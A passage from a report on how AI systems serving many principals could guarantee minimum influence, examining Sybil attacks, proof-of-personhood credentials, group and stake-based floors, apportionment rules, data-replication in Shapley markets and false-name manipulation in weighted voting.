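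Floors may also be worth more to a buyer than to their owners. A single floor of 0.02 rarely changes a decision, so its owner may sell it cheaply. But suppose a principal with a weight of 0.5 controls nine such floors, with the payoffs of the cake example, where one side needs more than two thirds of the weight to get everything. The principal now has a weight of 0.68 and gets the whole cake, although none of the nine floors would have been enough alone.

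### Making a sold credential less useful

Since an issuer can't see who controls a credential, the available defences are meant to make it less valuable to anyone except its owner. Re-authentication requires the original person to appear again, which stops a simple sale because the buyer can't supply the seller's iris or attend in the seller's place. The buyer can still hire the seller to come back each time, as operators did at Idena. Paying the seller repeatedly instead of once makes it more expensive to hold many credentials for long, but still possible.

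Revocation lets a person have the issuer cancel a credential that she has sold or lost and give her a new one. Buyers then can't rely on what they have bought. If a tenth of sellers reclaim their credentials each month, a purchased credential lasts ten months on average. If half do, it lasts two months and is worth a fifth as much. Ohlhaver and colleagues wrote that Worldcoin planned to offer reissue but, as far as they knew, had not done so by December 2023.

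Revocation only helps people who know they have something to reclaim. Idena displayed warnings during its tests to alert recruits whose operators held their keys, but recruits rarely realized their situation. Some may have been unable to read the warnings, and others may not have cared. Adler and colleagues add that if people can replace a credential too easily, the issuer may struggle to enforce its limit of one per person.

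A secret ballot also discourages vote buying. If nobody can find out how a person voted, a buyer can't tell whether she kept her promise, and has less reason to pay. With an AI system, each person would privately tell the system what she wants, and could change her instructions later without anyone else knowing. The protection disappears if an operator holds her key and gives the instructions himself, so the system would need to check that she is present, and preferably alone, when she gives them.

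Secrecy also makes it harder to verify that the system honours its floors. A receipt showing that a person's interests counted in a decision would let her check, but she could also show it to a buyer. In a small group, the decisions themselves may reveal enough to a buyer even without a receipt. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that making it harder to buy votes through the blockchain may encourage people to buy them in person.

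Idena had one defence that worked, at least for voting. From March 2021, operators could declare their accounts openly as a pool, which saved them from running a separate computer for each. In return, a pool had only one vote, whatever its size. By May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts held 61% of the accounts but about 2.4% of the votes, while independent accounts held 27% and about 89%. The independents were then able to change the network's rules. But the operators had accepted this arrangement because they wanted money. In an AI system where operators want influence, none would volunteer to have all its accounts counted as one.

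### Privacy and people who cannot enrol

Many people would be reluctant to give an iris scan in return for a share of influence. Ohlhaver and colleagues note that people can't easily replace an iris or a fingerprint after a leak. Several governments have restricted Worldcoin's data collection, though some later lifted their restrictions. Defenders reply that an issuer doesn't need to keep much data. It can record that someone has used a particular passport without recording which credential that person received, and the nullifiers prevent anyone from tracking the credential across services.

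This reply helps, but it conflicts with the defences against selling credentials. If the issuer keeps no link between a person and her credential, it can't tell which one to cancel when she asks for a replacement. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates as a compromise, so that a lost or sold credential soon stops working. A second problem is that an AI system must know people's interests to serve them, and those interests can reveal who they are. In a block of flats, a request to warm the nursery at five in the morning may identify a tenant as surely as a name would.

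Exclusion is a more serious objection, because a person who can't enrol has no floor at all. If the pool is fixed, that person's share goes to everyone else. The 850 million people without official identification are about a tenth of humanity, so leaving them out of a worldwide pool would raise each remaining person's guarantee by about 12%. People already enrolled would therefore have a small reason to be slow about enrolling the rest.

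Accepting several methods of enrolment would let more people in, but it would also allow more duplicates. A designer could also set aside a share of the pool for people who haven't enrolled and appoint an advocate to use it for them. That would remove the incentive to keep them out, but someone would have to estimate how many of them there are and judge what they want.

Young children and people with severe dementia could enrol but could not instruct the system, so someone else would have to do it for them. A parent of three young children would then control four floors. This may be reasonable, but from the outside it looks the same as a small pool at Idena, where groups of fewer than 15 accounts, many of them perhaps families, made up about 12% of the network. A system that accepts guardians needs some way to check them, which the credential doesn't provide.

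### The power of the issuer

An issuer decides who counts as a person. It can refuse applicants, cancel credentials, and possibly enroll invented people. Adler and colleagues point out that a hostile government might keep dissidents from obtaining credentials. Where floors depend on credentials, people whose credentials were cancelled would also lose any guaranteed say in what the system does. An issuer that invented as many people as it had honestly enrolled would control half of a fixed pool of guaranteed influence.

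Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) ask "Who verifies the verifier?" in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* and observe that most digital identity systems derive their legitimacy from central institutions such as national ID offices. They review alternatives in which participants judge one another. These alternatives distribute power more widely but bring back the weaknesses of vouching. Cryptography doesn't remove the need for someone to verify each person correctly at the start. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026), for example, builds on credentials from trusted authorities that attest to each person's uniqueness.

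If an issuer publishes its list of public keys, an auditor can count them without learning whose they are, and finding more credentials than inhabitants in a region would reveal forgery. Adler and colleagues also propose a governing body made up of many organisations, like the one that coordinates internet domain names.

The remaining safeguard is competition between issuers, but this lets one person hold several credentials. A designer therefore has to choose between exact equality under one issuer that everyone must trust and rough equality under several issuers that people can leave. For a small group whose members know one another, such as ten tenants, a single list kept by the group is probably good enough. For a system that serves millions, rough equality looks safer, provided that the system accepts only a few issuers and most people have access to all of them.

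### Firms, cities and states

Adler and colleagues explicitly limit personhood credentials to human beings, while noting that the law also treats corporations as persons. Many plausible principals of an AI system are organisations, which would have no floor of their own under this view.

Supporters can reply that an organisation's interests matter because of the people in it, and that those people have floors. The organisation would also keep its base weight. Extending verification to legal persons would not work, because the law lets one owner set up as many companies as it likes. If a firm created fifty subsidiaries, a company register would confirm that all fifty exist, and each would qualify for a floor.

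The reply is weaker when the verified persons depend on the organisation. In the block of flats with a floor of 0.1, ten verified tenants would each have a guaranteed weight of 0.01, and the property company would have none. The company could offer a rent reduction to any tenant who followed its instructions. If six accepted, it would control 0.06, more than the 0.05 it would have had if the floor were split equally between tenants and owners as groups. An employer could put similar pressure on its staff. Excluding organisations from the floor therefore gives them a motive to buy influence from the people it should protect.

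When the principals are states, giving each person an equal floor gives each state a floor proportional to its population. Suppose countries of 90 million, 9 million and 1 million people jointly own a system that reserves a fixed 0.2 of all influence for floors, and everybody enrols. The citizens of the largest country would together hold 0.18 of all influence through their floors, those of the second 0.018, and those of the smallest 0.002. This is correct if the aim is equality between persons. But the smallest country would probably not accept it as a safeguard, because it wanted protection against being outnumbered.

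## The view that floors belong to groups and coalitions

An equal floor for each country would give the smallest one the protection it wants. If the system reserves 0.2 of all influence for floors, each of the three countries gets 0.067. That is more than thirty times the 0.002 that the smallest country's citizens would hold through personal floors.

The case for group floors is that a system that adds up weighted utilities seldom overrules one person alone. More often, it overrules a minority whose members share a wish that most others don't, and it does so every time. Suppose 5 of a building's 100 residents use wheelchairs. Dividing a pool of 0.2 into equal personal floors gives the five a combined weight of 0.01, whereas dividing it equally between wheelchair users and everyone else gives them 0.10.

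One experiment gives this concern some support. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to train several methods of choosing which one to serve. Compared with serving coffee at random, the methods that learned a single policy for everyone raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several subgroups.

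Group floors also seem to address Sybil attacks directly. Ten accounts with the same wishes and beliefs, each with a weight of 0.02, affect the system's decisions exactly as one account with a weight of 0.20 would. A floor is meant to keep an interest from losing all influence, and one floor per interest is enough for that. If the ten accounts shared a single floor, a principal who registered nine copies of itself would gain nothing.

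Whether this works depends on the size of the group's guarantee. It could be the same for every group, grow with the group's membership, or match what the members could obtain without anyone else.

### An equal floor for every group

Equal floors reward groups for dividing. If the largest of the three countries splits in two, there are four floors of 0.05, and its two halves together hold 0.10 instead of 0.067. If it instead registers 90 provinces as separate countries, the provinces together hold 0.196 and the smallest country's floor falls back to 0.002. This is the fixed-pool formula with groups in place of identities. Founding a country is much harder than opening an account, but declaring a new user group in an AI system may not be much harder.

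Parties can also gain by splitting when they bargain instead of following a formula. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. If two parties divide one unit and get nothing without agreement, the product x(1 − x) is largest when each gets 1/2. If one of them splits into two, each of the three parties gets 1/3, so the one that split raises its total from 1/2 to 2/3. It has no more to offer than before, but the other party now needs two consents instead of one.

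Joining forces has the opposite effect and lowers a group's combined share. If two of three separate parties appoint a joint negotiator, their combined share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and the outsider's rises from 1/3 to 1/2. This is the joint-bargaining paradox, or Harsanyi paradox. Vidal-Puga (2005) explains in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* that John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people can end up worse off by bargaining as a coalition, though economists often assume they form coalitions to bargain from a stronger position. Vidal-Puga credits Chae and Heidhues with one explanation, which is that merging replaces each member's "right to talk" with a single right for the whole coalition.

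Vidal-Puga's reply is a bargaining procedure in which people keep this right when they join a coalition:

1. In each coalition, a randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the other members accept or reject it.
2. Once every coalition has agreed on a proposal, a lottery picks one of these proposals, and the members of the other coalitions vote on it.
3. After any rejection, the talks either start again or go on without the member or coalition whose proposal failed.

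In an earlier version, every coalition had the same chance of winning the lottery. Vidal-Puga makes the chance proportional to membership, so everyone is equally likely to make the final proposal, in a coalition or not. He tests the change on a three-person economy that other economists had used to show the paradox. When information is incomplete, two people who would get about 1.14 each separately get 1.13 each if they join forces under the earlier procedure, and 1.17 under the new one. In the simpler case of splitting one unit among three people, his formula gives everyone 1/3 whether or not two of them join.

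The new procedure also rewards a coalition for members who contribute nothing. Vidal-Puga considers two people who can produce one unit together and nothing apart, so each expects 1/2. One of them then forms a coalition with a third person who adds nothing to production. The recruiter's expected share rises to 7/12, the recruit expects 1/12, and the other producer's share drops to 1/3. The coalition's total is 2/3, the same share one person would get under Nash bargaining by posing as two. Extending the calculation to nine such recruits leaves the other producer with 1/11.

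Vidal-Puga defends this outcome by citing a negotiator who has to check with a spouse, which can help the negotiator because the other side must persuade two people. That is reasonable when the spouse decides independently, but the owner of an empty account would get the same advantage with no second person to persuade. If groups instead get influence in proportion to their membership, a Sybil attacker can add fake members rather than fake groups.

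### Minimum seats and the reward for dividing

Legislatures have long combined minimum guarantees with representation by population. Balinski and Young (1980), in *The Theory of Apportionment*, note that each American state gets at least one seat in the House of Representatives and each French department at least two deputies. When the nine member countries divided the seats of the European Parliament in 1976, an earlier agreement guaranteed each country at least the number of seats it had held in the previous Parliament, from 6 to 36. These minimums totaled 198 of the 410 seats. Luxembourg received 6 seats, about ten times its proportional share of 0.57, while West Germany received 81 instead of a proportional 98.

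Seats come in whole numbers, so every apportionment method has to round, and the direction of rounding determines whether a group can gain seats by splitting. Jefferson's method divides each population by a common number and rounds down, choosing the number so that the seats add up to the right total. Adams's method does the same but rounds up, so even the smallest state gets a seat. Balinski and Young say that, ties aside, a method encourages schisms if two parties that merge get no more seats than they had apart, and encourages coalitions if they get no fewer. They report that among methods that meet two conditions, only Adams's encourages schisms and only Jefferson's encourages coalitions. The conditions are that states with equal populations never differ by more than one seat, and that the way two states share their combined seats doesn't depend on the other states.

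The table below, calculated for this report, shows how both methods divide ten seats between two states with populations of 60 and 40. Each entry is the total number of seats held by all parts of the larger state.

| Method | Undivided | Four equal parts | Nine equal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Jefferson | 6 | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Jefferson, with at least one seat per state | 6 | 5 | 9 |

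Jefferson's method of allocating seats discourages states from splitting, but guaranteeing each state at least one seat removes that protection. Suppose two states with 60% and 40% of the population share ten seats. If the larger state splits into nine, its parts get nine seats and the smaller state gets one. Likewise, an AI system could use a rule for base weights that discourages splitting, then lose that protection by adding an equal floor for every group.

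Without a minimum imposed from outside, a party or state that splits in two gains little. Balinski and Young list five traditional methods, including Adams's and Jefferson's, under which merging two parties changes their combined total by at most one seat. One seat matters more in a house of ten than in a house of 400, and a state that splits repeatedly can gain several.

North and South Dakota joined the United States as separate states in 1889. Every state has two senators regardless of its population, so the former Dakota Territory got four senators instead of two. The extra seats alone don't show how much they motivated the division, since people in a territory that large had other possible reasons to want two governments.

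### A guarantee in proportion to size

If a group's guarantee grows in proportion to its membership, the group gains nothing by splitting. A country of 90 million gets 0.18 of all influence through floors whether it registers as one country or as ninety. The small country again has only 0.002, so this design can't protect a minority from being outnumbered. It can still keep the minority from being ignored, which many methods of training AI systems fail to do.

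Suppose 51% of evaluators prefer one answer and 49% another. Basic reinforcement learning from human feedback produces a model that always gives the first answer. So does Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a method that would give the first answer 51% of the time and the second 49%.

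When there are more than two answers, Kim and colleagues' method has to estimate how many people like each one best, because the evaluators only compare pairs. Everyone who likes an answer best will prefer it to each of its rivals, so that group can be no larger than the answer's lowest level of support in any pairing. The method chooses each answer with a probability proportional to this upper limit.

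For example, suppose 50% of evaluators rank three answers A, B, C, 30% rank them B, A, C, and 20% rank them C, B, A. In pairwise comparisons, the lowest support is 50% for A, 50% for B and 20% for C. Dividing these by their sum gives probabilities of 42%, 42% and 17%. The supporters of A and C each get 83% of their proportional share, and B gets more than its share because 70% of evaluators rank it second.

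Kim and colleagues prove that, with M possible answers, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share in all cases, which is a tenth when there are 20 answers. Their method did better in a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, where the worst-served group got 49% of its proportional share on average. The two standard methods left at least one group with nothing. This protection reduced overall approval. The films their method chose beat a random choice 60% of the time, compared with about 78% for the standard methods.

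Kim and colleagues' method also limits what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. A group that makes up a fraction w of the evaluators can't raise its favourite answer's probability above (w + 1)/2. A group of 20% can thus get its favourite answer at most 60% of the time, and the precise limit is often lower. In the film test, the average gain from manipulation was 0.061 under reinforcement learning from human feedback, 0.012 under Nash learning and less than 0.001 under one setting of the new method.

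This bound applies when a group's members change their answers, but not when the group adds members. Suppose 20 of 100 evaluators prefer answer B to answer A, so the method gives B 20% of the time. If one of the 20 registers 300 more accounts that also prefer B, B has 320 supporters out of 400 and the method gives it 80% of the time. Each account has answered honestly by the method's standards, yet B's probability exceeds the 60% maximum that a real group of 20 people could have reached.

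Brodkey and colleagues start with a list of groups, which may overlap, so their algorithm doesn't have to infer them. Information such as account settings shows who belongs to each group. The algorithm learns to give different users different answers, and it guarantees each group that no single fixed way of choosing answers would be much more popular with its members than the answers they already get.

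The coffee experiment covered 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. The researchers compared each group's satisfaction with the most that any single fixed policy could have given it. For the worst-served group, the best fixed policy would have given 1.08 times as much satisfaction as the new algorithm did, compared with 1.28 times for Nash learning. The researchers call the study exploratory, and they chose the groups by judgement after looking at part of the data.

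These guarantees don't draw on a fixed total. Tea drinkers can have tea while coffee drinkers have coffee, and adding another group barely affects the others. But a system that must make a single decision for everyone, such as how a block of flats with one roof and one budget should spend its money, can't resolve conflicts by personalising. Small groups also get weaker guarantees, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of members in the training data. It is about ten times as large for a group that makes up 1% of users as for the whole population.

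A splitter could also take over a group from inside. Brodkey and colleagues assume that the training data comes from independently sampled users. Suppose a landlord adds 15 false accounts to the group of five wheelchair users, all claiming to use wheelchairs and to want money spent on the car park. The system would then learn that the group wants this spending, and could fully meet its guarantee to the group while serving the landlord.

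Latham and Moharrami's method, which Brodkey and colleagues describe, is closer to a floor. It maximises the population's welfare while keeping each protected group's welfare above a specified level. Registering the same group twice would repeat a condition the system already meets, so copying a group should gain nothing. The landlord's false accounts could still distort the system's estimate of what the group wants, and somebody has to decide which groups to protect and how high to set each level.

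Any guarantee that depends on size needs a way to measure size. If the system counts accounts, the original attack works again. If it counts people, it needs the verification described in the previous section for every member of every group. It could count money or computing power, but then a group of poor people would count as small.

### What a coalition could secure alone

A guarantee can avoid counting members by giving each coalition at least what it could obtain without the other principals. Game theorists say a division that does this for every possible coalition is in the core. Critch left open what each principal could get by walking away, and this kind of floor makes that amount the minimum.

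Suppose an AI system manages energy in a block of flats. The property company could earn 900 a month from its equipment alone, the ten tenants together could save 100 with a shared battery, and everyone together could gain 2,000. A division in the core gives every group at least what it could get on its own, so the company receives at least 900 and the tenants as a group at least 100. If the company opens ten more accounts, it still has the same equipment, so its eleven accounts can earn only 900 between them and their combined guarantee stays at 900, as it would with any number of accounts.

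Splitting also can't raise the most that the company could receive in the core. A split adds new coalitions to satisfy and keeps all the old ones. Any division that satisfies every coalition after the split therefore also satisfies the original coalitions, once the company's accounts are added together.

The core is a weak floor because it guarantees the least to people without alternatives, who are the most likely to need a floor. A tenant who could save nothing alone is guaranteed nothing individually, and the tenants' shared guarantee of 100 does not determine how they should divide it. The core also gives principals a reason to exaggerate their alternatives, since the system may be unable to test whether the company could really earn 900.

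Some sets of guarantees cannot all be honoured. Suppose any two of three states could take control of a shared system worth 1. Each pair must then receive at least 1. Adding up the three pairs counts every state twice, so the total must be at least 1.5, but it is only 1. The core is therefore empty, meaning that any division of the value breaks the guarantee to at least one pair.

Even when the core isn't empty, it may allow many different divisions. In the energy example, the guarantees of 900 and 100 leave 1,000 to divide. If the system shares that sum equally among accounts, the company gets 91 of it with one account and 524 with eleven, so it again gains by splitting.

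The Shapley value determines every party's share. If the parties arrive in random order, each one's share is the average amount by which its arrival increases what those present can achieve. A party can sometimes increase its share by splitting into several accounts. In a unanimity game, the parties produce 1 if everyone takes part and nothing otherwise, so the last to arrive is credited with the full 1. Two parties are equally likely to be last, so each gets 1/2. If one splits into two accounts and both must take part, each of the three participants is last a third of the time, and the party that split gets 2/3 in total.

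The result depends on how the splitter divides its power to consent. The table gives calculated totals for a party facing one other party, when the two can produce 1 together and nothing apart. In the last column, the splitter declares its accounts as one coalition under Vidal-Puga's revised procedure.

| Accounts held by the splitter | What it can secure alone | Shapley value | Vidal-Puga's procedure |
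|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two, and both must consent | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Two, one of them empty | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Two, and either can consent | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Under the Shapley value, opening an empty account achieves nothing. A principal who splits into two accounts gains only by making each one indispensable, for example by putting the building's roof in one subsidiary and its electricity contract in another. If either account can make the deal alone, the principal loses by splitting, because the other party can make the two compete. This is an obstacle to invented accounts, but it offers little protection against companies whose lawyers can divide essential assets among subsidiaries.

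A variant by Guillermo Owen treats each declared coalition as a single party before dividing its share among the members. The splitter would then get 1/2 in every row of the table if the system knew which accounts belonged together. But a splitter has an incentive to hide that, just as no operator seeking influence at Idena would declare its accounts as one pool.

### Discounts for accounts that behave alike

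If principals won't reveal which accounts belong together, the system could try to infer this from how the accounts behave. Quadratic funding suits this approach because its match is a sum over pairs of donors. When everyone gives 1, each pair of donors to a project adds 2 to the match. Ten donors form 45 pairs, so the project receives its ten gifts plus a match of 90. A correlation discount reduces the match for any pair of accounts that tend to support the same projects.

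Suppose accounts with identical histories attract only a tenth of the usual match. One person with ten identical accounts then attracts 9 instead of 90, while ten strangers who agree about this project but usually support different ones still attract the full 90. The discount works without passport checks or iris scans, and it is equally effective against a script that creates accounts and an operator who pays real people to copy instructions.

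Ten neighbours who honestly agree about everything also get 9. People with a common disability, language or faith may support the same causes year after year because they have the same needs. The discount reduces their influence because they are a group, even though group floors are supposed to protect cohesive minorities. It also gives honest people a reason to support causes they don't care about or to hide some of their real preferences.

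A splitter can do the same thing deliberately. Each of its ten accounts could give half its money to the target project and half to a different popular project. If this makes the accounts look unrelated, the target receives a match of 45, five times what the identical accounts got, despite receiving only half as much in gifts. The decoy gifts cost money, but the splitter may not mind if they go to projects it likes.

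Faking diversity would often be easier in an AI system than in quadratic funding, because a principal can state a preference without paying for it. A property company could have one account ask for blue doors, another for green doors and a third for quieter lifts, while all three ask for higher rents. As with the false beliefs about facts that affect nobody's choices, the company only has to make its accounts disagree about things it doesn't care about. The system could ignore such differences and compare accounts only on important decisions, but honest members of a minority agree most on those decisions.

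## The view that floors should follow total stake

A third way to set the floor is to guarantee each account a weight in proportion to its stake. A party with 5% of the stake gets the same total guarantee whether it uses one account or fifty, so the system doesn't need to scan irises or compare preferences to guess which accounts belong together. De Frutos and others proved that proportional division is the only kind that resists both splitting and merging.

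### A stake-based floor over several rounds

A floor that follows stake can still stop a party's weight from collapsing. After each observation, the fixed-share update redistributes a fraction α of the total weight according to a list of shares, v. The original algorithm divided this weight evenly, but Koolen and de Rooij show that any fixed list works. If v lists each party's initial share of the stake, a party with 5% of the stake keeps a weight of at least α × 0.05.

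Suppose Bob put in 5% of the money for the cake-cutting robot and Alice put in 95%. Their starting weights equal their stakes, and α is 0.1. As before, Alice is 90% sure of red and Bob is 90% sure of green. The table shows the update applied to five red cakes followed by two green ones.

| Cakes seen | Bob's weight without a floor | Bob's weight with the stake-based floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
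| 1 red | 0.0058 | 0.0102 |
| 2 red | 0.00065 | 0.0060 |
| 3 red | 0.00007 | 0.0056 |
| 5 red | 0.0000009 | 0.0056 |
| 5 red, 1 green | 0.000008 | 0.048 |
| 5 red, 2 green | 0.00007 | 0.29 |

Bob's weight never falls below 0.005, and one green cake restores it almost to its starting value. After five red cakes, he gets his way in a decision if his gain is more than about 180 times Alice's loss. Without the floor, his gain would have to be more than a million times her loss.

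If Bob divides his stake among ten accounts, each has 0.5% of the total stake and a minimum of 0.0005. Their minimums still add up to 0.005, and if they all share his beliefs, their combined weight matches the table in every round. With an even v, the ten accounts would raise his minimum from 0.05 to 0.091. As with any fixed-share floor, giving the accounts opposed beliefs doesn't help him either.

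Setting floors by stake also removes the harm from drift. When the system topped up weights evenly across accounts, the total weight of a splitter with 11 of 20 accounts rose from 0.10 to 0.55, though it predicted no better than the others. With v set to stake, the same top-ups pull each party's weight back towards its share of the stake.

The protection is modest, and no value of α can guarantee Bob more than his 5% stake. Raising α to 0.5 would give him a minimum of 0.025, but the weights would then respond less to evidence, and at α = 1 they would never move from the stakes.

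### What could count as stake

For a jointly controlled AI system, stake could mean the money a party contributes, the computing power or data it supplies, or how much it stands to lose from the system's decisions. A measure of stake is suitable only if the system can check it and a party can't borrow stake cheaply or count it twice.

| Measure | Can the system measure it? | Can a party borrow it? | Can a party copy it? |
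|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, if parties pay it in | Yes | No |
| Computing power | Yes, by setting test work | Yes, by renting machines | No, but one machine may pass several tests |
| Data | Only roughly, by its effect on a model | Yes, under licence | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Exposure to consequences | Only by estimate | Partly, through contracts | Several accounts can claim the same exposure |

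Money comes closest to the theory, since moving $100 between accounts never creates more than $100. But borrowing is a serious problem if the system sets v only once. A party could borrow $1 million at 5% a year, register it as stake, repay it the next day, and keep the floor for about $137 in interest. The system can prevent this by counting only money that stays locked up and recalculating v whenever somebody withdraws. A borrower then has to pay interest for as long as it wants the influence.

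Computing power raises the same problem, because a party can rent machines for the day of the test. It could also use one machine to pass tests for several accounts in turn. Testing all the accounts at once would prevent this reuse, just as Idena's simultaneous puzzles made it hard for one person to maintain several accounts. Computing power also loses value as hardware improves, so a share based on the initial contribution would overstate what early members provide.

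Data fails the test most clearly. Suppose ten parties hold equal amounts of data, and the system measures stake by volume. If one of them submits its data under nine more names, it appears to hold 10/19 of the total, about 53%. Extra accounts bring the same gain under a fixed-pool floor. Mixing data with other measures reduces the gain but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier example, where data counted for 0.2 of the stake, this party's share from data would rise from 0.02 to 0.105.

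### When copied data earns more

A system could instead measure data by how much it improves a model. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) lists twelve studies that use the Shapley value to divide revenue among data sellers. Each seller's share is based on the average improvement its data brings across every order in which the sellers could arrive.

A copy of a dataset adds nothing to a model that already has the original, but the Shapley value still assigns it a share of the revenue. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, give the example of two sellers with identical data, who should each receive half the revenue. If one of them sells the same data again under a false name, that seller receives two thirds and the other receives one third.

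Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) observed this effect in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An honest party had images of 0 and 8, and another party had images of 2 and 8. They pooled their data to train a model that recognised all three digits. The second party then posed as up to four more parties with the same images. As it added copies, its combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell.

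In another experiment, ten parties each supplied 1,000 images of a different digit, and one party made up to 50 copies of its set. That party would have been rewarded for the copies even though they slightly lowered the model's overall accuracy.

The copier's gain is limited when data has diminishing returns, meaning that a dataset improves a model less the more data the model already has. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that in this case the copier's total Shapley payment never falls as it adds copies, and approaches what the data would be worth on its own. The first copy brings the largest gain.

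Their example has three parties. On average, one party's data adds 3 when it arrives first, 2 when it arrives second and 1 when it arrives last. Each position is equally likely, so the party's Shapley payment is 2. If the party makes a copy, it has two accounts, and the earlier one to arrive sets its position among the three real parties. Its chance of being first rises to 1/2, its chance of being second stays at 1/3, and its chance of being last falls to 1/6. Its total payment rises to 7/3.

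### Payment rules that resist copying

Ohrimenko and colleagues make copying unprofitable by charging every account for what it gains from the shared model. An account that supplies data must also submit a prediction task of its own and pay for the improvement on that task, so someone who copies data across several accounts pays for the same improvement several times.

For example, suppose two parties can each reach 60% accuracy alone and 90% together. Each pays 0.3 for the improvement and receives 0.3 for its data. If one adds a copy, it pays 0.6. When the value of a group's data is just the accuracy it makes possible, the copier's share of the payments rises from 50% to 56%. Ohrimenko and colleagues use a different measure, which adds each account's own improvement to the accuracy of the model. The copier's two accounts then still receive half the payments, or 0.45, so the copier loses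 0.15. In their digit experiment, the copies together were likewise worth as much as the honest party.

The proof assumes that copies don't change the trained model, that extra data never harms it, and that adding a dataset to a larger collection helps at least as much as adding it to a smaller one. The last assumption is the opposite of diminishing returns, although Ohrimenko and colleagues note that their result doesn't always need it. Falconer and colleagues object that the rule requires every seller to have a prediction task. This requirement may be easier to meet in an AI system with many principals, since they all want something from it, but their benefits are harder to measure than the accuracy of a digit classifier.

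Han and colleagues instead look for rules that give less credit for copies. One is the Banzhaf value, which averages a party's contribution over every possible group of the others and so gives more weight to middle-sized groups than the Shapley value does. They also propose a "Robust Shapley value", which reduces the credit for contributions to small groups. The table extends their three-party example using their formulas.

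| Accounts held by the copier | Shapley payment | Banzhaf payment | Robust Shapley payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Adding a little noise to the copies barely helps the copier under these two robust rules, as long as the altered copies contribute almost nothing new. But under the Robust Shapley value, the honest owner of a single dataset receives 1.5 instead of 2.

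These rules deter copying by leaving part of the value unassigned, which is awkward when the system is dividing influence. In the example of two parties with identical data, the Banzhaf value gives each of them 1/2. If one makes a copy, the three accounts get 1/4 each. The copier still has 1/2, the honest party has lost half its share, and nobody receives the remaining 1/4. If the system rescales the weights to sum to 1, the copier has 2/3, the same as under the Shapley value. The rule therefore works only if the leftover weight goes to a default objective, but then a spiteful party can again reduce someone else's influence by making copies.

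A similar weakness affects a rule by Agarwal and co-authors that penalises data for resembling other data. According to Falconer and colleagues, it leaves some revenue undistributed and doesn't stop spiteful sellers. Ohrimenko and colleagues add that it reduces payments to honest sellers, much as the correlation discount reduces the influence of neighbours who honestly agree.

Falconer and colleagues change how the market estimates what a model could do without some of its data. The usual method fills the gaps with values predicted from the remaining data, so a seller can earn credit for information that overlaps with a rival's. Their method prevents this, and they prove that copying then brings no gain. However, changing the estimate cannot help with exactly identical datasets if the rule treats them alike and pays out everything, because three such datasets must then receive a third each,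 whoever owns them.

It would be simpler to leave data out of the stake used to set a floor and pay for it separately. If the system then paid for copied data by mistake, it would lose money, but the copier would not gain lasting influence.

### Proportional weight and unequal power

Even when votes are allocated by money, a party can have more or less power than its share suggests if decisions need a minimum amount of support. In a weighted voting game, each party has a number of votes, and a proposal passes if its supporters' votes reach a threshold. The Shapley-Shubik index measures a party's power as the probability that it is pivotal, meaning that its votes bring the total up to the threshold when parties join in random order.

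Suppose the property company has 10 votes and its ten tenants have one each. The company has half of the 20 votes and is equally likely to arrive in any of 11 positions. If a proposal needs 14 votes, the company is pivotal when between 4 and 10 tenants have already joined. This happens in 7 of the 11 positions, so its power is about 64%. If it splits into ten accounts with one vote each, all 20 accounts have equal power, and the company's ten accounts together have 50%.

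| Votes needed out of 20 | Company's power with one account | Company's power with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 91% | 50% |
| 14 | 64% | 50% |
| 17 | 36% | 50% |
| 20 | 9% | 50% |

Splitting hurts the company when a simple majority is enough and helps it when everyone must agree. Small changes in the threshold can have a large effect. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with three parties that have two votes each, one of which splits into two accounts with one vote each. If all six votes are necessary, that party's combined power rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It falls to 1/6 if five votes are enough and stays at 1/3 if four are enough.

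Aziz and colleagues prove that in a game with n parties, splitting into two accounts can multiply a party's Shapley-Shubik power by at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2. In the worst case, the party keeps only 2/(n + 1) of the power it had. They also show that determining whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large game. This difficulty offers little protection when the parties have small whole numbers of votes, because the calculation is then manageable.

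Under a unanimity rule, a party can gain power by splitting into several accounts, without having to calculate anything. Aziz and Paterson (2009), in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*, show that if one of n parties splits into m + 1 accounts, its power becomes (m + 1)/(n + m). One of three parties could therefore raise its power from 1/3 to 9/11 by using nine accounts. If all the parties split into the same number of accounts, each has the same power as before.

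Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021) found in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* that the large players' combined Shapley-Shubik power is never more than twice their share of the votes, no matter how many accounts they use or how they divide their votes among them. If the large players hold 30% of the votes, for example, the small players keep at least 40% of the power.

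The result assumes that all votes are whole numbers and that every small player has one vote and can't split. If the large players hold half the votes or more, as the company does, the bound lets them have all the power and so protects nobody. It also limits only the large players' combined power. If three parties have 97, 2 and 1 votes and all must agree, the party with 2% of the votes has a third of the power, far more than twice its share.

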